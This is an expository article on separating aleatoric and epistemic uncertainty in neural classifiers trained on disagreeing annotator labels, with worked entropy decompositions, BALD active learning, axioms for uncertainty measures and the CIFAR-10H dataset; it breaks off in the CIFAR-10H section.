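# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in neural classifiers trained on disagreeing human labels

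## Two kinds of uncertainty and how they are computed

A neural classifier takes an item, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. It learns from examples that people have labelled. Its probabilities can stay well away from 0 and 1 for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when people may label the same item differently, so that even a perfect model could not be sure of the next person's answer. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the training data contain too few similar examples to determine what the probabilities should be.

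The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. Someone paying for labels wants to buy them where they will improve the model, and so needs a way to tell from the model's outputs which kind of uncertainty is present.

### One photograph, ten annotators

Suppose ten people label a blurred photograph of an animal, and six answer "cat" and four answer "dog". The photograph's *label distribution* is the share of annotators who would give each label in the whole pool from which these ten came. Nobody observes it directly, and the ten votes give only a rough estimate, (0.6, 0.4). A pool that splits 60 to 40 in favor of "cat" produces exactly six "cat" votes about 25% of the time, but an evenly split pool does so 21% of the time, and a pool that splits 80 to 20 does so 9% of the time.

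There are two usual ways to turn the votes into a training target. A *hard label* keeps only the majority answer, here (1, 0). A *soft label* keeps each class's share of the votes, here (0.6, 0.4). *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) builds both this way from the same votes on the emotions in short texts. Under hard labels, a photograph that six of ten annotators call a cat gets the same target as one that all ten call a cat.

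The usual measure of how spread out a distribution is comes from information theory. For a distribution p over labels k, the *entropy* is

H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) log₂ p(k)

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. With two labels, the maximum is 1 bit. The 6–4 split has an entropy of 0.971 bits, nearly the maximum, while a 9–1 split has 0.469 bits. Papers that use natural logarithms report entropy in nats, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats.

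Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of labels that would remain even for someone who knew the true label probabilities. If the pool of annotators really splits 60 to 40, that spread is 0.971 bits, and collecting more votes won't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what the label probabilities are, which more data can reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, the forecast has high aleatoric uncertainty and little epistemic uncertainty. A forecast of 20% based on too little data to be reliable has considerable epistemic uncertainty.

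Aleatoric uncertainty depends on what the model receives as input. A sharper photograph of the same animal might resolve the annotators' disagreement. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists input that is insufficient to determine the label among the sources of aleatoric uncertainty, along with measurement error and physical randomness. Calling this uncertainty "irreducible" therefore means that collecting more labels for the same kind of input would not reduce it.

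Some papers on annotator disagreement use the two terms the other way round. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) and *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) both describe disagreement among annotators as epistemic uncertainty, presumably because the annotators are the ones in doubt. For a model that predicts the annotators' answers, the same disagreement is aleatoric.

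### What a network learns from soft labels

Before anyone can separate the two kinds of uncertainty, the network has to give probabilities that could match a label distribution at all. Whether it does depends on the training target. The standard training loss is *cross-entropy*, which compares a target p with a prediction q:

H(p, q) = −Σₖ p(k) log₂ q(k)

With the soft label (0.6, 0.4) as the target, the cross-entropy loss is 0.971 bits for a prediction of (0.6, 0.4) and 1.420 bits for (0.9, 0.1). The hard label "cat" reverses the order, giving a loss of 0.737 bits for (0.6, 0.4) and 0.152 bits for (0.9, 0.1). The loss keeps falling as the predicted probability of "cat" approaches 1.

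The minimum under soft labels is exactly the label distribution in the target. To see why, add and subtract the entropy of p:

H(p, q) = H(p) + Σₖ p(k) log₂ [p(k) / q(k)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term does not involve the network. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the prediction lies from the target. It is never negative. Since ln x is at most x − 1, its negative, the sum of p(k) ln [q(k)/p(k)], is at most the sum of q(k) − p(k), which is at most zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The divergence is zero only when q = p. The loss is therefore smallest when the prediction equals the soft label, where it equals H(p), the entropy of the target. A loss with this property is called a "proper scoring rule". In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) require such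 a loss for training a network whose probabilities are meant to be interpreted literally.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh show that the corresponding gradient, which determines how training changes the network's raw scores, is q(k) − p(k) for each label. At a prediction of (0.9, 0.1), the gradient for "cat" is 0.3, so gradient descent lowers that score until the prediction reaches 0.6, where the gradient is zero. They also prove that the expected loss and expected gradient stay the same if training instead draws one of the ten votes at random in each pass through the data and uses it as the only label. The random draw adds a variance of 1 − Σₖ p(k)² to the gradient, which is 0.48 for the 6–4 photograph and zero for a unanimous one. Hard labels therefore lose information because of the majority vote, not because training uses one label at a time.

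A network does not reach this minimum separately for every item, because all items share its weights. The accuracy of the target also depends on the votes. If the pool actually splits 80 to 20, the ten votes still pull the prediction for this photograph towards 0.6, and only similar photographs with different votes can correct the error.

The effect on real data is easy to miss if you check only accuracy. Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on 3,700 texts, each rated for politeness in five classes by an average of 6.7 people. Hard and soft labels gave nearly the same accuracy, 52.00% and 51.98%. But the KL divergence between the annotators' shares and the predictions fell from 0.430 with hard labels to 0.361 with soft ones, over ten training runs of each. Accuracy depends only on the top label, which can be the same for a 60–40 prediction and a 99–1 prediction.

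### Several versions of one network

A single network's output of (0.5, 0.5) doesn't show why the network is uncertain. Its training data may have included thousands of similar photographs on which people split evenly, or nothing similar at all. Comparing several plausible versions of the network can distinguish these cases. If they all return (0.5, 0.5), the training data were apparently sufficient to determine that prediction. Very different probabilities indicate that the data were insufficient.

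Bayesian statistics defines "plausible" exactly. It starts with a prior distribution over the network's weights and updates it on the training data. The resulting posterior distribution assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a modern network, so researchers collect a few *posterior samples*, each a complete version of the network with its own predictions. There are three common ways to get them.

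Dropout requires the least extra work. Many networks switch off a random share of their units at each training step to prevent overfitting, then use all of them for prediction. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that one can keep switching units off at random during prediction, pass the same item through the network repeatedly, and treat each pass as an approximate posterior sample. This does not change the trained network, but the repeated passes take time. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) used 50 passes per image and reported that this often made prediction 50 times slower.

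An *ensemble* is a set of separately trained networks whose predicted probabilities are averaged. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train the same architecture several times, five by default, each time with different random initial weights and the data in a different order. They gave every network the full dataset. Resampling the data for each network, which is common with other kinds of model, made the results worse because each network then sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. The method was not originally Bayesian. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) calls it heuristic but notes that each network can count as a sample from the posterior. It also gives a possible reason for the method's good reputation, which is that independent training runs can reach several modes (regions of good weight settings), while dropout samples all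 derive from one parent network and may cover only one.

Markov chain Monte Carlo is the most literal approach. In its simplest form for neural networks, each step moves the weights down the gradient as in ordinary training and then adds Gaussian noise of a matching size:

θ ← θ − α∇U(θ) + √(2α) ε

Here θ stands for the weights, α for the step size, ε for standard Gaussian noise, and U for the negative log posterior, up to a constant. The noise keeps the weights moving, and if the step size shrinks slowly enough, they visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In practice, small steps leave the sampler stuck in one mode. *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Zhang, Li et al., 2019) therefore varies the step size in cycles, using large steps to leave a mode and small steps to collect samples around the next.

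All three methods use a modest number of samples. Inoshita and Ueno compare them on one task, using 20 dropout passes, 5 ensemble members and 30 Markov chain samples. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026), which compares methods on networks for tabular data, a plain ensemble delivered most of the attainable improvement in prediction with the same amount of computation and without the settings that a sampler needs. This result is weaker evidence about the disagreement between members than about the quality of their averaged prediction. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves for one idealised case, in which the networks fit a fixed dataset exactly, that the variance across an ensemble grows with the square of the scale of the random initial weights, so doubling that scale quadruples the apparent epistemic variance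 with no change in the data.

### The entropy decomposition

For one item, M posterior samples give predictions q₁ to q_M. Their average q̄ is the model's overall prediction, and its entropy H(q̄) measures the total uncertainty. The *entropy decomposition* splits this entropy into two parts, and its derivation uses only the cross-entropy identity above.

Start from the definition of entropy:

H(q̄) = −Σₖ q̄(k) log₂ q̄(k)

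Replace the q̄(k) in front of the logarithm by what it is, the average of the qₘ(k), and leave the one inside the logarithm alone:

H(q̄) = (1/M) Σₘ [ −Σₖ qₘ(k) log₂ q̄(k) ]

The bracket is the cross-entropy between sample m and the average. By the identity, it equals H(qₘ) + KL(qₘ‖q̄). Hence

H(q̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(qₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(qₘ‖q̄)

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual predictions. Each posterior sample gives a label distribution, and if that distribution were the true one, its entropy would be the aleatoric uncertainty. Since we don't know which distribution is true, the formula averages over the samples. The second term is the average distance of the predictions from their mean, and it serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. It is zero when all the predictions are identical and positive otherwise. In information theory, it is called the *mutual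 information* between the label and the choice of posterior sample.

Three items with two possible labels and two posterior samples each show the range of cases.

| Item | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| B | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
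| C | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.881 | 0.734 | 0.147 |

For item A, both samples predict an even split, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. For item B, each sample gives all its probability to one label, but the label differs between the samples, so the whole bit of uncertainty is epistemic. The average prediction is the same for both items, so it cannot distinguish them.

For item C, the average prediction (0.7, 0.3) has an entropy of 0.881 bits. The two samples have entropies of 0.469 and 1 bit, which average 0.734 bits, so the difference is 0.147 bits. Sample 1's KL divergence from the average prediction is 0.168 bits and sample 2's is 0.126 bits, which also average 0.147 bits. Although the two samples differ by 40 percentage points on the first label, the formula attributes five sixths of the total uncertainty to the labels.

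These numbers are coarse when there are few samples. Wimmer and colleagues point out that an ensemble of five to ten networks will systematically miss the less probable label distributions, and that this affects the epistemic term most. They also dispute that entropy and mutual information are the right measures.

The decomposition comes from several papers. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) used the difference between the two entropies to choose data, without the names aleatoric and epistemic. Kendall and Gal made those names popular in deep learning for images. For classification, they measured the epistemic part by the variance of the network's raw scores across dropout passes, so it is not quite right to credit them with the mutual information, as later papers often do. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian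 Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) set out the entropy decomposition with the two names attached, for networks that predict a number instead of a label.

Their experiment still illustrates well how the epistemic part should behave. They trained a network to label the pixels of street scenes on a quarter, a half and all of a set of 367 images. On new street scenes, the epistemic variance fell from 1.96 to 1.66 to 1.36 thousandths, while the aleatoric entropy showed no trend (0.106, 0.156, 0.111). The epistemic variance was far higher on indoor scenes, which the network had never seen, and the extra street images did not lower it. It was 10.9 thousandths after training on a quarter of the images and 11.8 after training on all of them. In a parallel test with a network that estimates distances, the epistemic variance on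 unfamiliar scenes did fall, so extra training data can fail to reduce it on such scenes but does not always fail.

Young proves that this can happen. In the simplest version, all training items come from region 0, where labels are fair coin flips, and a hidden bit fixes every label in region 1. For an item in region 1, the mutual information stays at exactly 1 bit no matter how many labels from region 0 are added, but a single label from region 1 reduces it to zero. More data can therefore reduce epistemic uncertainty only if it comes from the right region. This matters for active learning, which is about choosing which items to label.

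### Active learning and BALD

Unlabelled items are usually plentiful but expensive to label. In *active learning*, the model trains in rounds. After each round, it scores the unlabelled items, people label those with the highest scores, and training resumes on the enlarged labelled set.

Houlsby and colleagues begin from a natural aim, which goes back to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and David MacKay in 1992: choose the item whose label will, on average, most reduce the uncertainty about the model's parameters. Taken literally the aim is impractical. One would have to recompute the posterior for every candidate item and every answer it might receive, and then estimate the entropy of a distribution over a vast number of weights. But the expected reduction is a mutual information, and mutual information is symmetric. What the label reveals about the parameters equals what the parameters reveal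 about the label. So the score for an item x can use entropies of labels only, and one posterior is enough for all candidates:

BALD(x) = H(q̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(qₘ)

BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement) is the epistemic term of the decomposition. The score is high where the sampled predictions are individually confident but disagree, which makes their average uncertain. The original method used Gaussian processes. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) applied it to neural networks by estimating both entropies in the decomposition from dropout passes.

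The BALD score measures how much a label is expected to reduce uncertainty about which posterior sample is right, as items A and B show. Suppose both samples start with a weight of one half, and Bayes' rule updates the weights once a label arrives. For item A, both samples give each label a probability of 0.5, so either label leaves the weights unchanged. Labelling A therefore gives no information about which sample is right, and its BALD score is 0. For item B, a single label rules out one of the two samples. This reduces the uncertainty about which sample is right from 1 bit to 0, so the score is 1.

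Item C falls between A and B. With probability 0.7 the annotator gives the first label, and the weight of sample 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.643. With probability 0.3 the annotator gives the second label, and the weight falls to 0.167. The remaining uncertainty about which sample is right averages 0.853 bits, a reduction of 0.147, which equals the epistemic entry in the table. BALD would therefore send B to the annotators first, then C, and would not send A.

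A simpler and older rule picks the items with the highest total entropy. It scores both A and B at 1 bit, so the choice between them is random, even though a label for B would be the most useful one available and a label for A would be useless. The rule can also rank A above B. If the samples for B had given (0.99, 0.01) and (0.05, 0.95), the average would be (0.52, 0.48) and the total entropy just under 1 bit. The rule would then pick A, although B's BALD score would still be 0.815 bits. Houlsby and colleagues trace the rule to regression problems in which the noise is the same everywhere, so the aleatoric term is constant and dropping it does no harm. In classification the noise varies from item to item, and the rule keeps selecting items from the regions where labels are noisiest. In a dataset with human disagreement, those are the contested items.

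Depeweg and colleagues compared the two scores on three artificial regression problems, with 150 rounds of data collection and five repetitions. They measured the log-likelihood of new data, where higher is better. When the noise varied with the input, selection by the epistemic term (BALD) reached −1.79, against −1.92 for total entropy. On a simulated system with more complicated noise, it reached 1.18 against 0.57. On the remaining problem the results were about equal (−2.04 and −2.06), because total and epistemic uncertainty rose in the same places. The advantage of BALD therefore depends on noise and epistemic uncertainty being high in different parts of the data.

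It also depends on how good the posterior samples are. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) stresses that both terms of the decomposition are estimates based on the model's current posterior, and that they can be far off when data is scarce. In simple models that allowed exact computation, the BALD score was a poor guide to how much a prediction's uncertainty would eventually fall, but a better guide to how much the next label would reveal about the parameters. That may explain why BALD works as well as it does, since active learning proceeds a few labels at a time. BALD can be relied on not to waste labels on the 6–4 photograph only after the posterior samples have converged near (0.6, 0.4). Until then, the samples may disagree about it as sharply as they do about item B, in which case BALD will select it for labeling.

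## Two-answer examples where the entropy measures mislead

With posterior samples from a large network, it is hard to tell how far the two entropy terms are from the quantities they represent. For a single yes/no question, simple arithmetic gives every quantity exactly, so any error cannot come from a poor sampler or too few networks.

### An evenly split question

Suppose the annotator pool splits evenly on whether a comment is sarcastic. The true share of annotators who would answer "yes", θ, is 0.5, so the true aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit, however many annotators vote.

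A model of this item represents uncertainty about θ as a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, and each posterior sample is one draw from it. The usual starting point is the uniform belief, under which every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The average prediction is then 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The aleatoric term is the entropy of the yes/no split at each θ, averaged over the belief. The integral of −θ ln θ from 0 to 1 is 1/4, and the matching term for "no" adds another 1/4, for a total of half a nat, or 0.72 bits. The remaining 0.28 bits are the mutual information.

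Each vote updates the belief by Bayes' rule. After y "yes" votes and n "no" votes, the belief is a Beta distribution with density proportional to θʸ(1 − θ)ⁿ, and the averages can still be computed exactly.

| Votes (yes–no) | Total (bits) | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate | True aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.000 | 0.721 | 0.279 | 1 |
| 1–0 | 0.918 | 0.721 | 0.197 | 1 |
| 5–5 | 1.000 | 0.942 | 0.058 | 1 |
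| 7–3 | 0.918 | 0.861 | 0.057 | 1 |
| 50–50 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1 |

The aleatoric estimate rose from 0.72 to 0.99 even though the pool never changed. It starts low because it averages entropy over all the splits in the uniform belief, including many lopsided ones, such as 95 to 5, that have low entropy. Votes rule these out, so the average rises. The estimate therefore depends on the votes observed so far, although the quantity it estimates does not.

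A small epistemic reading doesn't guarantee an accurate aleatoric estimate, as the 7–3 row shows. An evenly split pool produces a 7–3 vote in either direction about 23% of the time, nearly as often as a 5–5 vote. The epistemic reading is then only 0.057 bits, but the aleatoric estimate is 0.139 bits too low.

The estimate can also be too high. If everyone in the pool would say "yes", the true value is zero, but after ten "yes" votes the estimate is still 0.36 bits. Wimmer and colleagues point out that, in general, the average entropy is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

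They found errors of this second sort in trained networks. They trained ensembles of ten networks on increasing shares of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and rescaled the entropies so that the maximum was 1. The average aleatoric estimate on test photographs was 0.71 with 1% of the training images and 0.05 with all of them. The test photographs were equally ambiguous throughout, so most of the 0.71 must have been epistemic uncertainty mislabeled as aleatoric.

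The estimates also depend on how the posterior samples are chosen. For networks trained on 1% of a set of handwritten digits, an ensemble gave 0.03 aleatoric and 0.02 epistemic uncertainty. A Laplace approximation, which draws samples from a Gaussian fitted around one trained network's weights, gave 0.01 and 0.77. Degrading the images by shrinking the digits to about 3 by 3 pixels did raise the ensemble's aleatoric estimate, as it should, from 0.005 to 0.53.

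### What a measure of ignorance should do

Wimmer and colleagues also object to the measures themselves. They list six axioms that measures of uncertainty should satisfy and check the entropy measures against them.

| Axiom | Requirement | Entropy measures |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | No measure is negative | Satisfied |
| A1 | Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the belief contains a single split | Satisfied |
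| A2 | Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest for the uniform belief | Epistemic fails |
| A3 | Spreading the belief around the same mean never lowers epistemic or total uncertainty (weak form), or always raises them (strict form) | Total fails the strict form; epistemic disputed |
| A4 | Moving the belief towards an even split, with its shape unchanged, never lowers aleatoric or total uncertainty (a strict form requires an increase) | No violation claimed |
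| A5 | Moving the belief, with its shape unchanged, leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged | Fails |

The failure of A2 is the most instructive. A two-point belief puts half its probability on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1. This could be a reasonable belief about whether annotators will label a sentence as Portuguese, if they are certain to agree because they can all tell, but the model can't predict their answer. The total uncertainty is 1 bit for both this belief and the uniform belief, but the mutual information is 0.28 bits for the uniform belief and 1 bit, the maximum, for the two-point belief.

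Wimmer and colleagues consider this backwards, because the uniform belief is the standard way to express complete ignorance, while the two-point belief excludes every split except two. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between the candidate predictions more than it measures ignorance.

Whether that is a fault depends on what one wants to predict. The ranking is right for predicting the next label. Learning the true θ would remove all the uncertainty about the Portuguese sentence's next label, but would still leave 0.72 bits on average under the uniform belief. A single vote would also remove all the uncertainty in the two-point case, but only a little under the uniform belief.

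The ranking changes when someone plans to collect several votes. In the two-point case, the first vote provides 1 bit of information about θ and later votes provide none. Under the uniform belief, the first vote is expected to provide 0.28 bits, the second 0.20 and the third 0.15. By the seventh vote the total is 1.03 bits, and it keeps growing. Mutual information is therefore the right score for buying one label, but it is the wrong one when estimating a label distribution from many. On datasets with real disagreement, people often want the label distribution, so the objection is stronger there than in ordinary classification.

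However, A2 contradicts the strict form of A3, so no measure can satisfy both. Replacing each candidate θ in the uniform belief by 1 with probability θ and by 0 otherwise keeps the mean the same and produces the two-point belief. Strict A3 therefore requires the two-point belief to have higher epistemic uncertainty than the uniform belief, but A2 forbids this.

Wimmer and colleagues' claim that mutual information violates A3 has not held up. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2023), which shares four of its five authors with the earlier paper, proves that spreading a belief around a fixed mean never lowers the mutual information. The KL divergence from a fixed mean is a convex function of the prediction, so extra spread cannot lower its expected value. The original example does not support the claim either. It goes from equal chances of θ = 0.45 and θ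 = 0.95 to the uniform belief, which moves the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, and the mutual information rises from 0.24 to 0.28 bits.

Mutual information does violate A5, but by less than the original paper suggests. For a belief spread evenly over the values from 0.3 to 0.7, it is 0.039 bits. Moving the interval to 0.45–0.85 raises it to 0.043 bits, not to the 0.08 that Wimmer and colleagues report. At the edge, from 0.6 to 1, it reaches 0.068 bits.

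Sale and colleagues consider this a serious defect, since the belief about θ is equally precise in all three cases. They propose replacing entropies with variances, using the variance of θ as the epistemic part and the average of θ(1 − θ) as the aleatoric part. Moving an interval does not change its variance, so the new measure satisfies A5. It still fails A2, giving 0.083 for the uniform belief and 0.25 for the two-point belief, but Sale and colleagues call that axiom controversial. *Not Just How Much, But Where* later applied the same axioms to a per-class rewriting of mutual information.

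The two kinds of measure have performed similarly in practice. Sale and colleagues trained five networks on pictures of clothing, then tested them on clothing pictures mixed with handwritten digits, which ought to have the higher epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information ranked a random digit above a random clothing picture 89.5% of the time, and the variance measure 88.2%. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the figures were 76.0% and 76.1%. This test shows only whether the measures detect unfamiliar input, not whether either one recovers the disagreement among annotators.

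Wimmer and colleagues also question whether the two parts should add up to total uncertainty. They think ideal measures would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum before the first vote. If the two shared a scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty would then leave zero aleatoric uncertainty, even for the comment on which people split evenly. The difference could only be a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. The entropy measures avoid this problem because their epistemic term starts at 0.28 instead of 1, but that starting value violates A2.

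### Several quantities under two names

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* traces much of the confusion to researchers using each term for several different quantities. According to the paper, they use "aleatoric" for the spread of the training labels, the spread of the test labels, the average entropy of the posterior samples, and the entropy that the prediction would keep after unlimited data. They use "epistemic" for the entropy of the parameters, the mutual information, and the amount by which unlimited data would lower the entropy of the prediction.

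Several of these quantities differ for the evenly split comment. The training labels, the test labels and the prediction after unlimited votes all have an entropy of 1 bit, whereas the average entropy of the samples starts at 0.72 bits. The mutual information starts at 0.28 bits, but unlimited votes don't lower the entropy of the prediction, because it is 50–50 at both the start and the end. The entropy therefore doesn't show that the model has learned the exact split. If a different group of people supplies the test labels, their spread can also differ from that of the training labels.

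The paper proposes to begin with a decision. Someone has to choose an action, and a loss function gives the cost of each action for each possible answer. The uncertainty in a prediction is then the expected loss of the best available action:

h(p) = minₐ Σₖ p(k) ℓ(a, k)

The loss determines the measure of uncertainty, h(p). If the action is to state a probability and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, the best action is to state p, and h(p) is the entropy. If the action is to name a number and the penalty is the squared error, h(p) is the variance.

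Other decisions can give different results. Suppose someone only has to guess "yes" or "no", loses 1 point for a wrong guess, and has a uniform belief about θ between 0.6 and 0.9. The best guess is "yes" for every θ in that range, so learning θ would not improve the guess, and the epistemic uncertainty for this decision is zero. The mutual information is still about 0.03 bits, because someone who has to state a probability would gain from knowing θ. A team that wants only the majority answer may therefore need a different epistemic score from a team that wants the label distribution.

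The expected loss also lets us define "reducible" uncertainty precisely, as the amount by which h is expected to fall when new data arrive. It depends on the loss, on how the model learns, and on which data someone collects. Young uses the construction in which the training data all come from the wrong region to show that no definition can make epistemic uncertainty equal to both the mutual information and the part that vanishes with more training data. The mutual information stays at 1 bit in that construction, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic under the first definition and none of it is under the second.

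### The entropy terms as estimates

On this view, the average entropy of the posterior samples estimates the entropy that would remain after unlimited data, and the mutual information estimates how far that data would reduce the entropy of the prediction. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proves that, for a Bayesian model whose belief would eventually settle on one value, both estimates minimize expected squared error under the model's current belief.

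This guarantees only that the model has made the best use of its belief, which may still be far from the truth. In the second row of the first table, a single vote leaves the aleatoric estimate at 0.72 bits whichever way it goes, because the expected change in the estimate under the model's own belief is always zero. The estimate is still 0.28 bits from the truth. The aleatoric and epistemic terms both depend on the same belief, which may also explain why others have found them to be correlated in networks trained on ImageNet.

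Mutual information can be a very inaccurate estimate of the long-run drop in total uncertainty from collecting more votes. After one "yes" vote on the comment, the mutual information is 0.197 bits, but if the pool is evenly split, more votes will eventually raise the total uncertainty from 0.918 bits to 1 bit.

The CIFAR-10 ensembles of Wimmer and colleagues, which *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* also cites, are a larger example. With 1% of the training images, total uncertainty was 0.94 on the rescaled measure and mutual information was 0.23. With the full training set, total uncertainty was 0.12, a fall of 0.82. Using the mutual information to forecast that fall gives an error of 0.59. Assuming that all the uncertainty would disappear gives an error of 0.12.

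In the paper's active-learning comparisons, BALD did better than selecting by total entropy, even though total entropy was the better forecast of the long-run fall. This is puzzling if BALD works by forecasting that fall.

In the paper's tests on two simple models, BALD was a better guide to what the next label would reveal about the parameters than to the long-run fall in uncertainty. One model was a fair coin with a Beta belief, the same model as for the comment, tested after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tosses. The other was a parallel case with continuous data. Each test was repeated with 50 random seeds, and in both models the two errors shrank as data accumulated.

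After one "yes" vote on the comment, the model gives a 2/3 probability that the next vote is also "yes". Under that probability, the expected gain in information about θ is 0.197 bits, which is the BALD score. The pool actually answers "yes" half the time, and with the correct probability the expected gain is 0.123 bits. BALD therefore overestimates the expected information gain from the next vote by 0.074 bits and the long-run fall in uncertainty by 0.279 bits.

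The smaller error is the one that matters for active learning, though the paper does not claim that the errors are always ordered this way. Information about the parameters also does not necessarily improve the predictions of interest, and the paper cites earlier work by the same authors in which scores aimed at predictions did better still.

### Deriving the terms from a loss

The entropy decomposition is an exact identity for any set of posterior samples, even poor ones, so these objections don't affect the algebra. It is harder to explain why the two terms of this split, rather than those of some other split, should be called aleatoric and epistemic.

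Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, offer a reason. They take a loss as their starting point, like the expected-loss approach, but draw labels from the model's predictions and score the true label distribution p against them. They call the expected score the *subjective risk*. With the logarithmic loss and M posterior samples, it splits into three parts:

(1/M) Σₘ H(qₘ, p) = KL(q̄‖p) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(qₘ‖q̄) + (1/M) Σₘ H(qₘ)

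Cross-entropy is linear in its first argument, so the left side equals H(q̄, p) = H(q̄) + KL(q̄‖p). The entropy decomposition then splits H(q̄) into mutual information and average entropy. The remaining term, KL(q̄‖p), is the bias, which measures how far the average prediction is from the truth.

For the evenly split comment, the left side is always 1 bit. Before any votes, the bias is zero and the other two terms are 0.279 and 0.721. After one "yes" vote, they are 0.197 and 0.721, and the bias is 0.082. The usual total uncertainty leaves out the bias, and computing it requires knowing p.

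The same derivation with the squared error gives the variance measures of Sale and colleagues. Each of the rival measures therefore belongs to a different loss, and they no longer look like competing theories of uncertainty. Alamri and colleagues use this to answer the axioms. Under the logarithmic loss, the epistemic term measures how far the sampled predictions lie from their average, and the two-point belief puts them as far away as possible. The loss also treats a step near 0 or 1 as larger than an equal step near 0.5, so a measure built on it has to violate A5. For example, moving a prediction from 98% to 99% halves the probability of the other answer, while moving it from 50% to 51% only lowers that probability from 50% to 49%.

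This is a good defence of the mutual information as a measure of something definite, but a weaker defence of the average entropy as a measure of human disagreement. The standard training loss uses the opposite direction, drawing labels from people and scoring the model. The noise term in that loss's decomposition is H(p), the true aleatoric uncertainty. Only the reversed loss has the average entropy of the model's own predictions in its place. Alamri and colleagues prefer the reversed direction because it heavily penalises a model for predicting things that almost never happen. That may be a sound reason, but it does not bring the average entropy any closer to H(p).

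Whether uncertainty is called aleatoric or epistemic also depends on how someone will use the model. Suppose two networks give the probabilities (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the same item. If one of them will be picked at random, their disagreement is 1 bit of uncertainty about which network it will be, which counts as epistemic. If the final model is the average of the two, its prediction is a fixed (0.5, 0.5), and the same 1 bit becomes part of that model's entropy, which people usually call aleatoric. The annotators are the same in both cases, so if the question is whether people would disagree, only the epistemic reading fits.

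### Which objections a new formula would answer

Replacing entropy with variance removes only some of the objections. The variance measures satisfy A5, so the failure of A5 is an objection to the choice of entropy. The uniform belief still scores low, and the aleatoric estimate still depends on what the model knows. Before any votes on the evenly split comment, the variance-based estimate is 0.167, which is 67% of the correct value of 0.25. The entropy-based estimate is 72% of its correct value. After a 5–5 vote, the figures are 92% and 94%, respectively.

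It is therefore a mistake to treat an average over the model's belief as a property of the annotators. Young also objects to an interpretation, namely that more data will remove whatever the mutual information measures. Neither problem requires a different formula, but both limit what one can conclude from a low or high value.

Posterior samples contain more information than their average entropy. Under the uniform belief, the estimate is 0.72 bits, but there is a 37% probability that the true aleatoric uncertainty is above 0.9 bits and a 22% probability that it is below 0.5. The probability that it exceeds 0.9 bits is 80% after a 5–5 vote and above 99.9% after a 50–50 vote. To judge whether people really disagree about an item, a reader can compute the entropy of each sample and look at the whole range, which stays wide while there are too few votes to tell.

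## CIFAR-10H: why one label per image is not enough

Most image datasets store one label per image, but it takes more than a few labels to tell whether people really disagree about an image. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 photographs. Researchers still use it to test uncertainty estimates.

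### Fifty judgements per photograph

The photographs are the test set of CIFAR-10, the collection on which Wimmer and colleagues trained their ensembles. Each is 32 by 32 pixels, and the classes include airplane, cat, deer and truck. People rarely disagree about sharp photographs of distinct objects, so the low resolution helped produce disagreement.

Peterson and colleagues recruited 2,571 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker chose one of ten labels for each of 200 photographs. An obvious photograph appeared after every 20 as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 workers who got fewer than 75% of these right. That left 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per photograph. If 60% of all such workers would label a photograph "cat", the share who do so in a sample of 50 still has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

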